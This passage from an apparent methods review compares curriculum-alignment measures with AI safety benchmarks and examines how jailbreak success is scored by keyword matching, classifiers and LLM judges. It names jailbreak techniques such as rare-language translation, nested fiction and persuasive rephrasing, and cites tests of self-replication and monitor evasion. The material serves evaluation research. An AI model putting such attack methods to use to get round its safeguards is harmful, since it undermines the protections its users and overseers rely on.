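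The lowest value, 0.40, was for grade 3 mathematics. The test and the standards matched fairly well on topics (0.67) but not on levels of demand (0.41). The fine grid showed that the test needed more items on understanding mathematical ideas and fewer on computation. It also showed that the grade 4 reading test, with an overall value of 0.47, covered only one of the 13 vocabulary topics in the standards.

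The refusal benchmark would narrowly pass Smithson's threshold, even though it has no items on the objective with the most weight. An author who uses a threshold should at least also require one or more items for every important objective.

*How Well Aligned are State Assessments of Student Achievement* (Polikoff, Porter and Smithson, 2011) applied the SEC method to 19 states and three subjects. According to NORC's *Development and Implementation of a STEM K-12 Indicator on State Assessment Policies*, only 7% of the mathematics items called for higher-order thinking, and 80% tested memory or routine procedures. NORC also cites a 2012 study by Yuan and Le of tests in 17 states that had a reputation for being demanding. That study used another method and found that fewer than 2% of the mathematics items called for higher-level thinking.

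Webb and Achieve found similar results in their own reviews. The counts of items at each level are easier to act on than an index, because the author can see from them which kind of item to write.

### Whether the index predicts achievement

P is meant to measure how well a test's content represents a standard, and that claim needs evidence. One approach is to check whether pupils do better on tests that match the curriculum, as they should if teachers follow it.

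Traynor studied mathematics in eleven states, using SEC data and results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress and TIMSS, an international study. She assumed that a state emphasises a topic in proportion to the number of objectives it devotes to it. In grade 4, these proportions were related to other signs of emphasis in the expected ways, but she calls this only weak support for the assumption.

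She then checked whether pupils did better on items that were better aligned with their state's curriculum. In grade 8 she found no significant relationship between alignment and the share of pupils who answered an item correctly, after controlling for other state and item characteristics.

This result could mean that the index is poor, that teachers don't follow the curriculum closely, or that other influences on scores are much stronger. Traynor suggests that other evidence might be clearer, such as whether independent panels with different trainers get the same results. That seems right, because P measures the alignment between two documents, and pupils' scores also depend on what happens in classrooms.

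The same problem would arise with AI models. A refusal benchmark that matches the company's standard perfectly would include many multi-step cases, so models would probably score lower on it than on the 20-item version. A rise or fall in scores as P increases therefore doesn't show whether P measures the match correctly.

### Evidence from teachers' surveys

Most other evidence about the index comes from studies of teaching, where a teacher's survey takes the place of the test and P measures how closely the teacher's lessons match a standard or a test. Early results were encouraging. In 1993 Porter and colleagues found correlations generally above 0.5 when they compared teachers' year-end surveys with their daily logs and with observers' ratings. In 1997 Gamoran, Porter and colleagues found a correlation of nearly 0.5 between how closely high school mathematics teaching matched a test and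 how much the pupils improved.

Polikoff and Porter expected to find a similar relationship when they surveyed teachers in six large American school districts. They compared alignment with value-added scores, which estimate how much a teacher contributes to pupils' progress after allowing for differences between pupils. AERA's *Study* (2014) describes the relationships as weak to nonexistent. Alignment was also unrelated to a broader rating that combined value-added scores with classroom observations and pupil surveys.

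AERA refers to 327 teachers, but that is the number of completed surveys. They came from 278 teachers, about 40% of those invited, and 49 of them taught and reported on both subjects. The study fell short of its target of 81 surveys per subject in grade 8. It could easily have missed a modest relationship, but probably not one as strong as the 1997 correlation.

Polikoff and Porter question whether value-added scores measure good teaching. *Time to turn the page on teacher evaluation 1.0*, from the American teacher-policy research organisation NCTQ, gives another possible explanation for the weak correlations. Teachers may have reported their lessons inaccurately because nobody had trained them to fill in the survey, a possibility Polikoff and Porter acknowledged. NCTQ also cites research by Chetty and colleagues that links value-added scores to pupils' later incomes. If those scores do capture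 something real, the weak correlations are a problem for the alignment index too.

Atchison, Garet and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Measures of Alignment with State Standards*, investigated the surveys more directly. They had run a randomised trial in 56 elementary schools of a coaching programme that used SEC to help teachers match their lessons to state standards. The programme raised measured alignment in mathematics and English, but pupils' achievement didn't improve, so the team examined whether the measure was at fault.

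In one study, topic alignment predicted teachers' value-added scores. A rise of 0.1 in the topic index was associated with value-added scores that were 0.09 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.05 higher in English. Neither alignment on cognitive demand nor the full index, which combines topics with demand, predicted value-added scores. These are correlations, and teachers who cover the right topics may also be better in other ways.

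The problem with demand seems to come from how teachers answered the survey. The emphasis they reported varied by topic and was generally consistent with the standards, but they reported nearly equal emphasis on every kind of demand, whatever the topic. They may have taught that way, or they may not have understood the categories.

To test how informative teachers' answers were, Atchison and colleagues created 1,000 simulated teachers who answered at random. Most real teachers scored higher than the simulated ones on topics. On cognitive demand, many real teachers had scores that random answers could have produced, and in English the real and simulated averages didn't differ significantly. Scores on the full index were still better than chance, presumably because of the topics.

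Atchison, Garet and colleagues (2022) published the analysis as a journal article, *The Validity of Measures of Instructional Alignment With State Standards*, which presents it as a validity argument in the tradition of Kane. It shows why the most detailed index is not always the best. A second dimension makes the grid more informative only if people can code that dimension accurately. Otherwise it adds noise, and the simpler index can be more useful.

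Benchmark authors still have reasons to code cognitive demand. The teachers were recalling a whole year of their own lessons, whereas benchmark reviewers can reread each item. In the refusal example, ignoring demand would also raise P from 0.50 to 0.70 and hide the lack of multi-step items. Reviewers can easily code whether a prompt has one message or several. Judging whether a model has to infer a hidden purpose is harder, and they may disagree about it as much as the teachers seem to have done.

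Authors can test this before relying on the full grid. They can have two panels code the same items separately and compare how well the panels agree on topic and on demand. They can also shuffle the demand codes among the items many times and recalculate P each time. If the real codes give about the same P as the shuffled ones, either the items were spread over the demand levels without regard to topic or the reviewers couldn't tell the levels apart. The two panels' agreement on demand helps to show which.

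## Mapping AI benchmarks onto laws and risk lists

Reviewers of school tests sort the items into a grid and compare the result with a curriculum. Researchers have started doing the same with AI benchmarks, using a law or a list of risks in place of the curriculum. Some benchmarks contain tens of thousands of questions, too many for a panel to read, so a language model usually does the sorting.

### Europe's Code of Practice as a written standard

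The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, such as language models. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and companies may rely on codes of practice to show that they comply, according to the law firm Jones Day's commentary *EU AI Act* (2025). The European Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Code is voluntary, and the Commission promised companies that follow it a "reduced administrative burden", according to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

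The safety chapter lists four systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, loss of control, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The first draft, in November 2024, also listed large-scale discrimination and automated AI research as separate risks. The Code describes capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (what it tends to do) that may contribute to these risks. It doesn't weight the categories or specify how many questions each one needs, as a test blueprint would.

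### Sorting 194,955 questions

Bench-2-CoP, a framework from 2025, compares existing benchmarks with this Code. The team behind it took 13 capabilities and nine propensities from the Code, which makes 22 categories. They then collected six benchmarks that AI companies often cite when they release models:

- MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions on 57 subjects.
- BBQ tests for social bias.
- CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.
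- BIG-Bench Hard has 23 tasks on which earlier models did badly.
- Humanity's Last Exam has very hard questions written by academics and other experts.
- TruthfulQA has questions that tempt a model to repeat common misconceptions.

Five researchers with backgrounds in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions by hand. They practised together on 20 questions, then worked alone. At least two researchers labelled each question in about a fifth of the sample, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached a consensus. They took at least 30 questions from each benchmark because a proportional sample would have included only two from TruthfulQA.

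They next gave the same questions to three language models and compared the models' labels with their own. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. About 78% of its capability labels matched the researchers' labels, and it found about 76% of the capability labels the researchers had assigned. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had kappas between 0.67 and 0.77. The team then had Gemini label all 194,955 questions, allowing several labels or none for each.

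| Benchmark | Questions | Labelled by people | Most common label, with its share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 115,700 | 317 | Hallucination, 77% |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 160 | Discriminatory bias, 93% |
| CommonsenseQA | 10,962 | 30 | Hallucination, 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 30 | Unreliable performance, 73% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 30 | Unreliable performance, 74% |
| TruthfulQA | 790 | 30 | Hallucination, 93% |

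Across the corpus, 104,640 questions (54%) counted as tests of a tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state false information, 56,249 (29%) as tests of bias and 36,258 (19%) as tests of unreliable performance. MMLU and BBQ dominate these totals, so the team also averaged each category's share across the six benchmarks. The averages were 61.6% for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for bias. They add up to more than 100% because a question can have more than one label, so they don't show how benchmark authors divided their effort.

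No questions covered three capabilities (evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, and automated AI research) or two propensities (colluding with other AI systems and failing to coordinate with them). Several other categories had very few questions: 31 on offensive cyber capabilities, 17 on CBRN weapons, 15 on power-seeking, 11 on self-reasoning and five on autonomy.

### What the labels include

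Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU. The team acknowledges that these questions test hallucination only incidentally, because a model that doesn't know a fact may pick the wrong option. Gemini was instructed to include a category if the question tested it explicitly, if a correct answer necessarily demonstrated it, or if the question's main concern related to it. Almost any factual question can meet the second condition, so these instructions encouraged the hallucination label.

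The count for processing several modalities, such as images and sound, is worse. Gemini gave this label to 9,502 questions, including 6,649 from MMLU, a text benchmark. The team explains that many of these questions describe something visual in words, such as a geometry diagram. Gemini's instructions may have contributed, since they defined the category as processing "text, images, audio, video", and every question contains text. This category accounts for 81% of all capability labels. Without it, at most 1.1% of the corpus tests any capability on the list.

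Gemini labelled 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of hallucination, 1,852 as tests of a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, and 1,855 as tests of unreliable performance. The near-identical numbers suggest that it gave all three labels to the same questions. The harmful-use labels are probably wrong, because a model's answer to a hard chemistry or history question is weak evidence of whether it would use its abilities to hurt someone. Yet the team praises this exam as the only benchmark to test harmful use meaningfully.

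A label can also match a category's wording but not its intended meaning. In Bench-2-CoP's worked example, Gemini classed a puzzle about pushing a boulder across an 8 by 8 grid as long-horizon planning. Regulators concerned about that capability presumably mean plans that a model carries out over days or weeks. Webb's depth-of-knowledge ratings are designed to catch this kind of mismatch, but Bench-2-CoP has no equivalent.

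These problems grow when the researchers combine categories into the four systemic risks. The Code doesn't assign capabilities and propensities to specific risks, so the researchers did this themselves and added up the counts. The last column of the table uses only the categories closest to each risk.

| Systemic risk | Team's count | Share of corpus | Questions in the closest categories |
|---|---|---|---|
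| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| CBRN weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on CBRN capabilities |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber capabilities |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 31 on autonomy, self-reasoning or power-seeking |

The team concludes that the industry is well equipped to measure risks from misinformation and stereotypes. The 88.2% figure is weak support for this, because almost all the questions it counts are exam questions, BBQ's bias questions or text questions mislabelled as multimodal. Only 0.3% of the corpus directly concerns manipulation. The low figures are inflated too. For example, 813 of the 844 questions on loss of control are categorised as misalignment with human intent, but the team found that most of those are philosophy exam questions about ethical theories. A model can answer these correctly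 and still ignore its user's instructions.

### Training questions in the count

MMLU's test has about 14,000 questions, compared with the 115,700 MMLU questions in Bench-2-CoP. The difference is almost certainly training material. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) divides MMLU into 99,800 auxiliary training questions, 285 development questions, 1,500 validation questions and 14,000 test questions. These rounded figures add up to about 115,600. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) puts the auxiliary set at 90,000 questions and reports that many of them also appear in other benchmarks.

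CommonsenseQA has the same problem. The *Dataset Card for "commonsense_qa"* from Hugging Face, which hosts the data, lists 9,741 training questions, 1,221 validation questions and 1,140 test questions. The training and validation questions total 10,962, the figure in Bench-2-CoP, so the corpus appears to include both sets and leave out the test questions.

Together, the training questions make up about 109,500 of the 194,955, or 56%. Developers' reported scores don't include them, so they shouldn't count as evidence about what developers measure. Removing them would leave about 85,400 questions, more than two-thirds of them from BBQ. At least 63% of those left would concern bias, and at most 31% would concern hallucination. This would reverse the main finding on raw counts, that benchmarks test hallucination more than anything else.

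The averaged shares are less sensitive to this, because each benchmark counts equally whatever its size. They could still change if MMLU's training questions differ from its test questions. The zeros aren't affected, since removing questions can't add any on self-replication. The smallest counts can't rise unless the missing CommonsenseQA test adds to them.

### Which benchmarks are missing

The team chose the six benchmarks, and none was built to detect dangerous capabilities. A set of common-sense questions, for example, is not meant to test whether a model can copy itself to another computer. The zeros therefore apply only to these six benchmarks, not to AI evaluation as a whole.

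By June 2025, other researchers had published tests for all three capabilities with no questions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare AI agents with human experts on machine-learning research. In April 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests skills that a model would need to replicate itself. SHADE-Arena, from June 2025, tests whether an AI agent can carry out a harmful task without a monitor noticing.

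Bench-2-CoP acknowledges such work, mentioning confidential evaluations by outside organisations, including METR. It says it deliberately limited its corpus to the benchmarks that companies most often disclose. Its evidence supports the conclusion that these six scores alone couldn't show compliance with the Code. But it also claims that no established methods or early-warning systems exist for detecting the three capabilities, and a sample that excludes specialised tests can't support that claim. The 210 safety benchmarks in Yu and colleagues' review would have been a fairer corpus for testing it, although many specialised tests would need adding.

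### How well language models sort school items

Education offers a better test of language models as raters, because subject experts have already matched thousands of school items to written standards. *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models* (Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers, 2025) used 3,011 mathematics and reading items from kindergarten to grade 5. Experts had matched each item to one skill, such as locating fractions on a number line. The study paired every item with its correct skill and three false matches: a skill from the other subject, a skill from a different area of the same subject, and a neighbouring skill from the same area. This gave 12,044 pairs.

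In the first task, a model saw one pair at a time and had to decide whether the item matched the skill. GPT-4o-mini was right in 77% to 93% of cases, depending on the grade and subject, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse. Three-quarters of the pairs were false, so a rater that rejected every pair without reading it would be right 75% of the time. The researchers preferred F1, which combines the share of rejections that were correct with the share of false matches caught. The same rater would have an F1 of 0.86. GPT-4o-mini scored between 0.83 and 0.95, and fell below 0.86 in three of the 12 combinations of grade and subject, but it rejected far fewer true matches than that rater would.

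The errors were concentrated in the hardest cases. GPT-4o-mini easily rejected a reading skill for a mathematics item, but on neighbouring skills its accuracy fell as low as 45% in mathematics and 49% in reading, no better than chance. The researchers had told the model to call a pair misaligned only with clear evidence. When they instead told it to call a pair aligned only with very clear evidence, the lowest figures rose to 54% and 71%, but the model rejected more of the correct pairs. Changing one sentence of the instructions therefore changed how many items appeared to match.

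The second task was closer to Bench-2-CoP. GPT-4o-mini had to choose the right skill from a list of 12 to 36. Its first choice was correct for 81% of grade 2 mathematics items but 39% of grade 3 reading items. When it could name five skills, on average they included the correct one 88% of the time in mathematics and 83% in reading. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues suggest that reading skills are harder to identify because they are more abstract and overlap more. For an item about the meaning of "tragic" in a short passage, the model chose a general skill for learning vocabulary, but experts had labeled the item as using context clues.

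In the third task, a simpler program first compared the wording of each item with all the skills and kept the 15 most similar. GPT-4o-mini's first choices usually improved, for example from 80% to 88% in kindergarten mathematics, and the larger GPT-4o reached 92%. But the filter sometimes discarded the right skill. In grade 5 reading, the share of items with the right skill among GPT-4o-mini's top five fell from 97% to 84%. According to the abstract, filtering put the right skill in the top five more than 95% of the time, but only kindergarten and grade 1 mathematics reached that level.

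These models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. Telling neighbouring categories apart is still likely to be difficult with risk lists, because "autonomy", "power-seeking" and "evading human oversight" overlap at least as much as reading skills do. Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues recommend that a model handle the clear cases and people review the ambiguous ones.

### Checking rare categories

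Gemini's kappas of 0.75 and 0.82 are respectable, but they mostly reflect common categories such as hallucination and bias. If only 17 questions in the corpus concern CBRN weapons, the expected number in a sample of 597 is about 0.05, which is too few to show whether Gemini recognises such questions. The team also used the same 597 questions to choose the best of three models and to report its accuracy, which slightly inflates the result.

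Small error rates also matter in a large corpus. If Gemini wrongly assigned a category to one question in 10,000, the category would gain about 19 false hits, more than the total count for CBRN weapons, power-seeking, self-reasoning or autonomy. Gemini could also miss relevant questions. MMLU has a whole subject on computer security, yet Gemini found only 29 MMLU questions on offensive cyber capabilities. That count may be right, since many security questions are about defence, but the average kappa can't show whether it is.

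A small amount of expert review would help. The five smallest non-empty categories contain 79 labels between them, which an expert could read in an afternoon. The expert could also look for missed questions by reading a sample from the subjects where they are most likely, such as computer security and virology. The team argues that the zeros would hold even with a substantial error rate. That is plausible for self-replication, which school and university exams don't cover, but less certain for categories with vaguer definitions.

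### Writing a benchmark from the rules

Bench-2-CoP starts with benchmarks and looks for matching rules. In AIR-Bench 2024, Yi Zeng and colleagues started with the rules instead. They broke down eight government regulations and 16 company policies into a single list of 314 detailed risk categories, then wrote 5,694 prompts to cover them. Every category therefore has prompts, and a reader can trace each prompt to a type of behaviour that some government or company restricts.

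Each category has about 18 prompts on average, which is enough to spot a model that usually complies with a kind of harmful request but not to show that a model rarely does. A model that declines all 18 could still comply with up to about 15% of similar requests, at the 95% confidence level. Combining so many documents also makes the overall score harder to interpret. If one company allows its model to write election advertisements and another forbids it, the first company's model would lose points under a category taken from the second company's policy, even though it followed its own developer's policy. A buyer or regulator should look at the categories that apply to the intended use, not the total.

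COMPL-AI, released in October 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, translates the requirements of the EU's AI Act into technical ones and selects existing benchmarks to measure each. This is quicker than writing new questions, but it covers each legal requirement only as well as the existing benchmarks do.

Both projects came out before the Commission published the final Code of Practice in July 2025. Rules change faster than benchmarks, and an author who advertises a benchmark as regulatory has to update the mapping when the rules change.

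### Applying Porter's and Webb's measures

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have applied Porter's index or Webb's criteria to an AI benchmark. Mapping studies such as Bench-2-CoP report only counts and percentages, but the counts are enough for a rough calculation that shows how far the school measures apply to AI benchmarks.

If all 22 categories have equal weight, as objectives do in Porter's method, each should have 1/22, or 4.5%, of the labels. Hallucination, bias and unreliable performance all exceed this share, so together they contribute 0.136 to the index. Multimodal processing contributes 0.045 and the other categories together contribute 0.029, for a total of 0.21. If this many questions were scattered at random across the categories, the index would be above 0.99. Without the dubious multimodal labels, the index falls to 0.17.

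Surplus questions lower the index here, as they did for the refusal benchmark. Keeping only 2,000 labels in each of the three largest categories would raise it from 0.17 to 0.42 without adding anything about dangerous capabilities. An even spread across categories also isn't a sensible goal, because a question about bias takes far less work to write and run than a test of whether a model can copy itself.

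Webb's first criterion, six items per area, is too lenient because 16 of the 22 categories meet it. Even CBRN weapons would pass, with 17 questions in a corpus of nearly 195,000. Webb's depth criterion is more useful because a reviewer would ask whether a question on nuclear physics requires the kind of help a weapon-maker needs.

The number of questions in a category shows whether the category is empty and limits how precisely anyone can estimate a model's behaviour there, but it doesn't measure the quality of the questions. One long task in which a model tries to obtain computing power and install a copy of itself may provide more evidence about self-replication than 1,000 multiple-choice questions on the subject. A content map for dangerous capabilities should therefore record each task's format (a question, a conversation or a chain of actions with tools) as well as its topic. Reviewers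 could code format reliably, and recording it would distinguish a model that knows about an attack from one that can carry it out.

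## How answers are scored

A prompt can match its objective and still give a misleading result if the scoring rule measures something other than the intended behaviour. In the example of 95 refusals to 100 harmful prompts, the evaluator needs a way to identify refusals. A program can search for phrases like "I can't help", a trained classifier can give each answer a risk score, an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) can follow a written rubric, or people can label the answers themselves. If the scorer produces a number on a scale, the evaluator picks a cut-off to turn each score into a verdict, then averages the verdicts into a percentage. The choice of scoring method or cut-off can change that percentage even if the answers stay the same.

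Research on jailbreaks showed early that scorers can count useless answers as harmful. It usually measures the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get an answer the scorer counts as harmful. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The published example looked like the start of bomb-making instructions, but the full answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

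Their own scorer, StrongREJECT, asks an LLM judge whether the model refused, and how specific and how convincing the answer is. The judge rates the last two from 1 to 5, and the program rescales them to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

StrongREJECT gives a useless answer a score of 0, the same as a refusal. Souly and colleagues tested it on 1,361 answers that people had rated for how far the jailbreak succeeded. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overrated the answers by 0.48 on average, while StrongREJECT overrated them by 0.01. The phrase search's ranking of the 17 jailbreaks was negatively correlated with the human ranking (rank correlation −0.39), while StrongREJECT's ranking was close to it (0.85). The comparison favours StrongREJECT somewhat, because the same team designed the scorer and the human rating task.

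Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable. A low StrongREJECT score can therefore come from a model that is willing to help but answers badly, so the score reflects how dangerous a model's answers are better than how willing it is to give them.

### Three scorers, three rankings

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight jailbreaks on three open models with the same 50 harmful requests. They scored the answers with a keyword match, a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers, and the model Qwen3-30B using the StrongREJECT rubric. The table gives success rates for four of the attacks and the average for all eight.

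| Attack | Keyword match | Classifier | LLM judge with rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rare languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rephrasing | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranks first among the eight attacks under the first two scorers and last under the third. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the translated answers from one model and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English. When asked for a letter making false accusations to someone's employer, the model wrote a sentence describing such a letter. The sentence contained no refusal phrase, so the keyword match counted it as a success.

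Keyword matching also counts some successful attacks as refusals. In a test of persuasive rephrasing against the model Vicuna, the judge counted all 50 requests as successes, while keyword matching counted 46. So for at least four requests, the judge accepted an answer that contained a refusal phrase.

Nguyen and colleagues had no human labels for the individual answers, so the table shows that the scorers disagree but not which one is right. Some of the disagreement may come from how each procedure chose among several answers to the same request.

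### Cut-offs and repeated attempts

Nguyen and colleagues counted an answer as a success if its StrongREJECT score was above 0.5. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores exactly 0.5 and fails, while one rated 3 and 4 scores 0.625 and passes. If every answer got a 3 and a 4, the success rate would be 100% and the average score 0.625. If the judge then lowered one rating by one point on every answer, the success rate would fall to 0%, but the average would fall only to 0.5.

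The number of attempts matters as well. Many studies count a request as a success if any of *K* answers passes. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the chance of at least one success is 1% for one attempt and about 60% for 90. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, ten harmless answers to each request would give a measured success rate of about 40%.

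Attack rankings can change too. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat the science-fiction story by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points when Nguyen and colleagues limited both attacks to five answers per request. They also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the limit on answers may not explain the whole reversal.

In another experiment, each of the 50 requests was sent unchanged 100 times to Llama 2. Every request got at least one answer without a refusal phrase, and the LLM judge counted half the requests as successes. Some answers were incoherent, but users can also repeat a request, so a single refusal may hide a real risk. An evaluator who reports success within *K* attempts should state *K* and use the same value for every model.

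### Accuracy, false positives and kappa

Evaluators find out how often a judge errs by comparing its verdicts with human labels. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a defence for models that process audio, includes such a check on 500 answers.

| | Judge says safe | Judge says unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People say unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |
| Total | 274 | 226 | 500 |

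Accuracy is the share of the judge's verdicts that match the human label, here (271 + 183)/500, or 90.8%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that the judge calls unsafe, 43/314 or 13.7%. The false-negative rate is the share of unsafe answers that it calls safe, 3/186 or 1.6%.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, as the Brennan–Prediger kappa does, but it estimates chance agreement from how often each rater chooses each label. Here chance agreement is (314/500 × 274/500) + (186/500 × 226/500) = 0.512, so kappa is (0.908 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512) = 0.81.

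Most evaluators would be happy with these figures, yet the judge puts the unsafe rate at 45.2% when people put it at 37.2%. The distortion grows for safer models. If θ is the true share of unsafe answers,

reported rate = θ × (1 − false-negative rate) + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate

The model that refuses 95 of 100 harmful prompts and answers the other five harmfully has a true unsafe rate of 5%, but its expected reported rate with this judge is 0.05 × 0.984 + 0.95 × 0.137 = 17.9%. For a model with a true rate of 1%, the expected reported rate is 14.5%. The first model is five times as likely to give a harmful answer, but its reported rate is only about 1.2 times as high.

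*SARSteer* argues that its published attack success rates are upper limits because the judge tends to label doubtful answers as harmful, and that the rates therefore understate the benefit of its defence. That conclusion holds if the judge's error rates are the same with and without the defence. But a defence changes how a model words its answers, which may change the error rates of a judge that is sensitive to wording.

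### How well safety judges match human labels

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six scorers on two sets of human-labelled answers. Five scorers used the same LLM as judge, so differences among them came from their procedures. The sixth was HarmBench's classifier.

Three people each labelled the 400 answers in the first set as failed, partly successful or successful jailbreaks. Their agreement was 0.82 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa. JADES, which splits each request into weighted sub-questions and grades the answer to each, matched the human labels 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. Mu counted partial success as success, which lowers the match rate of any scorer that requires a complete answer.

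The second set has 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 as successful. A scorer that called every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time, so accuracy alone means little. JADES reached 95.2% accuracy. The JailbreakBench scorer, which asks the judge for one overall verdict, reached 85.5%, but people disagreed with about 35% of the successes it reported. The published figures imply that it wrongly counted about 30 answers as successes and missed about 18 of the 73. It would report a success rate of 26%, which is close to the 22% that people found only because many of its errors cancel out.

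JADES may have had an advantage on the first set, because its developers created that set. It also came first on the second set, which the developers of a rival scorer created.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels of answers from four open models to 100 HarmBench requests under five attacks. On a balanced subset, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to plain requests and 58% on another's. Accuracy also varied by topic. Changing the cut-off didn't help, because the judges' scores barely separated harmful from harmless answers.

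Part of the gap between the two studies comes from how the answers were sampled. To save effort, the team labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful. This removed the clear refusals, which judges usually get right, and left many of the answers most likely to fool a judge. The result therefore shows how judges perform on difficult cases, not on all answers.

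People rated only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) as harmful, although the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless. Even a good judge can have this high a share of false alarms when harmful answers are rare. JADES wrongly flagged 5.8% of the failed jailbreaks in Mu's first set. At that rate, if only 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, it would flag about 574 harmless ones, so at most 15% of the answers it flagged would be harmful. Some attacks generate thousands of answers per request, and one false alarm is enough to count as a success. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate, which samples many answers, had the lowest rate after the team corrected for false alarms.

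The team also offers a subset of 41 requests on which judges are more accurate, averaging 70%. Part of that gain probably arises because the team chose the requests using the judges' results on the same data. The subset also leaves out harms that are hard to recognise, so a benchmark built from it would have more accurate scores but worse coverage.

The two studies' human labels don't measure quite the same thing either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* told its labellers to judge whether the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. A benchmark that measures how useful answers are to a criminal would need different labels.

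Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, found that the judge models Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they wrongly reported them. With one prompt, Fanar missed 20 violations for every false alarm, and adding examples to the prompt cut this to about five. Another judge reported too many violations. One judge's safety filter prevented it from grading some answers, especially ones that contained violations. Dropping these ungraded answers would make the tested model look safer, so Mu used a judge model without such restrictions.

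### Style, apologies and length

A harm scorer should give an answer the same score when only its presentation changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 100 labelled answers as bullet points, news or stories. People who labelled the new versions agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. But HarmBench's classifier missed 12% of the harmful answers in their original form and 36% when they were rewritten as stories. Another classifier, WildGuard, went from missing 2% to missing 12%. The sample had only 50 harmful answers, so these increases amount to 12 and five answers, and the exact rates are uncertain.

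Adding text caused more errors. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original answers, classified every harmful answer as safe when Eiras and colleagues put harmless passages before and after each one.

Apologies have a similar effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, showed 11 LLM judges two copies of the same answer, one with an apology in front, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict is a tie. GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, while Command R tended to choose the one without it. In a more realistic test that compared answers from two different models, adding an apology to one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 percentage points. Swapping the order of the answers changed win rates by up to 29 points.

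Rewording an answer to make it longer without changing its meaning had little effect on win rates, moving them by less than 2.5 points. This doesn't contradict the findings of Eiras and colleagues, who added new, harmless material instead of lengthening the same content.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people weren't necessarily the most resistant to these tricks. If most safe answers in the labelled data contain an apology, a judge can match the labels by detecting apologies, so agreement on one dataset doesn't show how well it will score a model that apologises and then complies. Most of the judges in these two studies date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may be less easily misled, but an evaluator can run the same checks on any judge.

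### Agreeing with experts and tracking outcomes

Human labels are themselves a substitute for what evaluators care about, such as whether an answer would help someone do harm. Researchers can rarely measure that outcome directly, but they can estimate a comparable outcome in education.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of American mathematics lessons for pupils aged about nine to eleven. They compared these ratings with those of trained experts who had watched video of the lessons, and with the teachers' value-added scores for their pupils' progress. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is based on how often two sources rank a pair of lessons in the same order. It is 1 if the sources always agree, −1 if they always disagree and about 0 if they are unrelated.

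The models' ratings were closer to one another than to the experts' ratings. Models that matched the experts better didn't track learning better, and in many cases their ratings were more negatively related to it. Combining models often made the results worse, even when Hardy and Kim kept only the lessons on which the models were unanimous. The choice of model and prompt accounted for only about 15% of the error, so changing either would probably not fix it.

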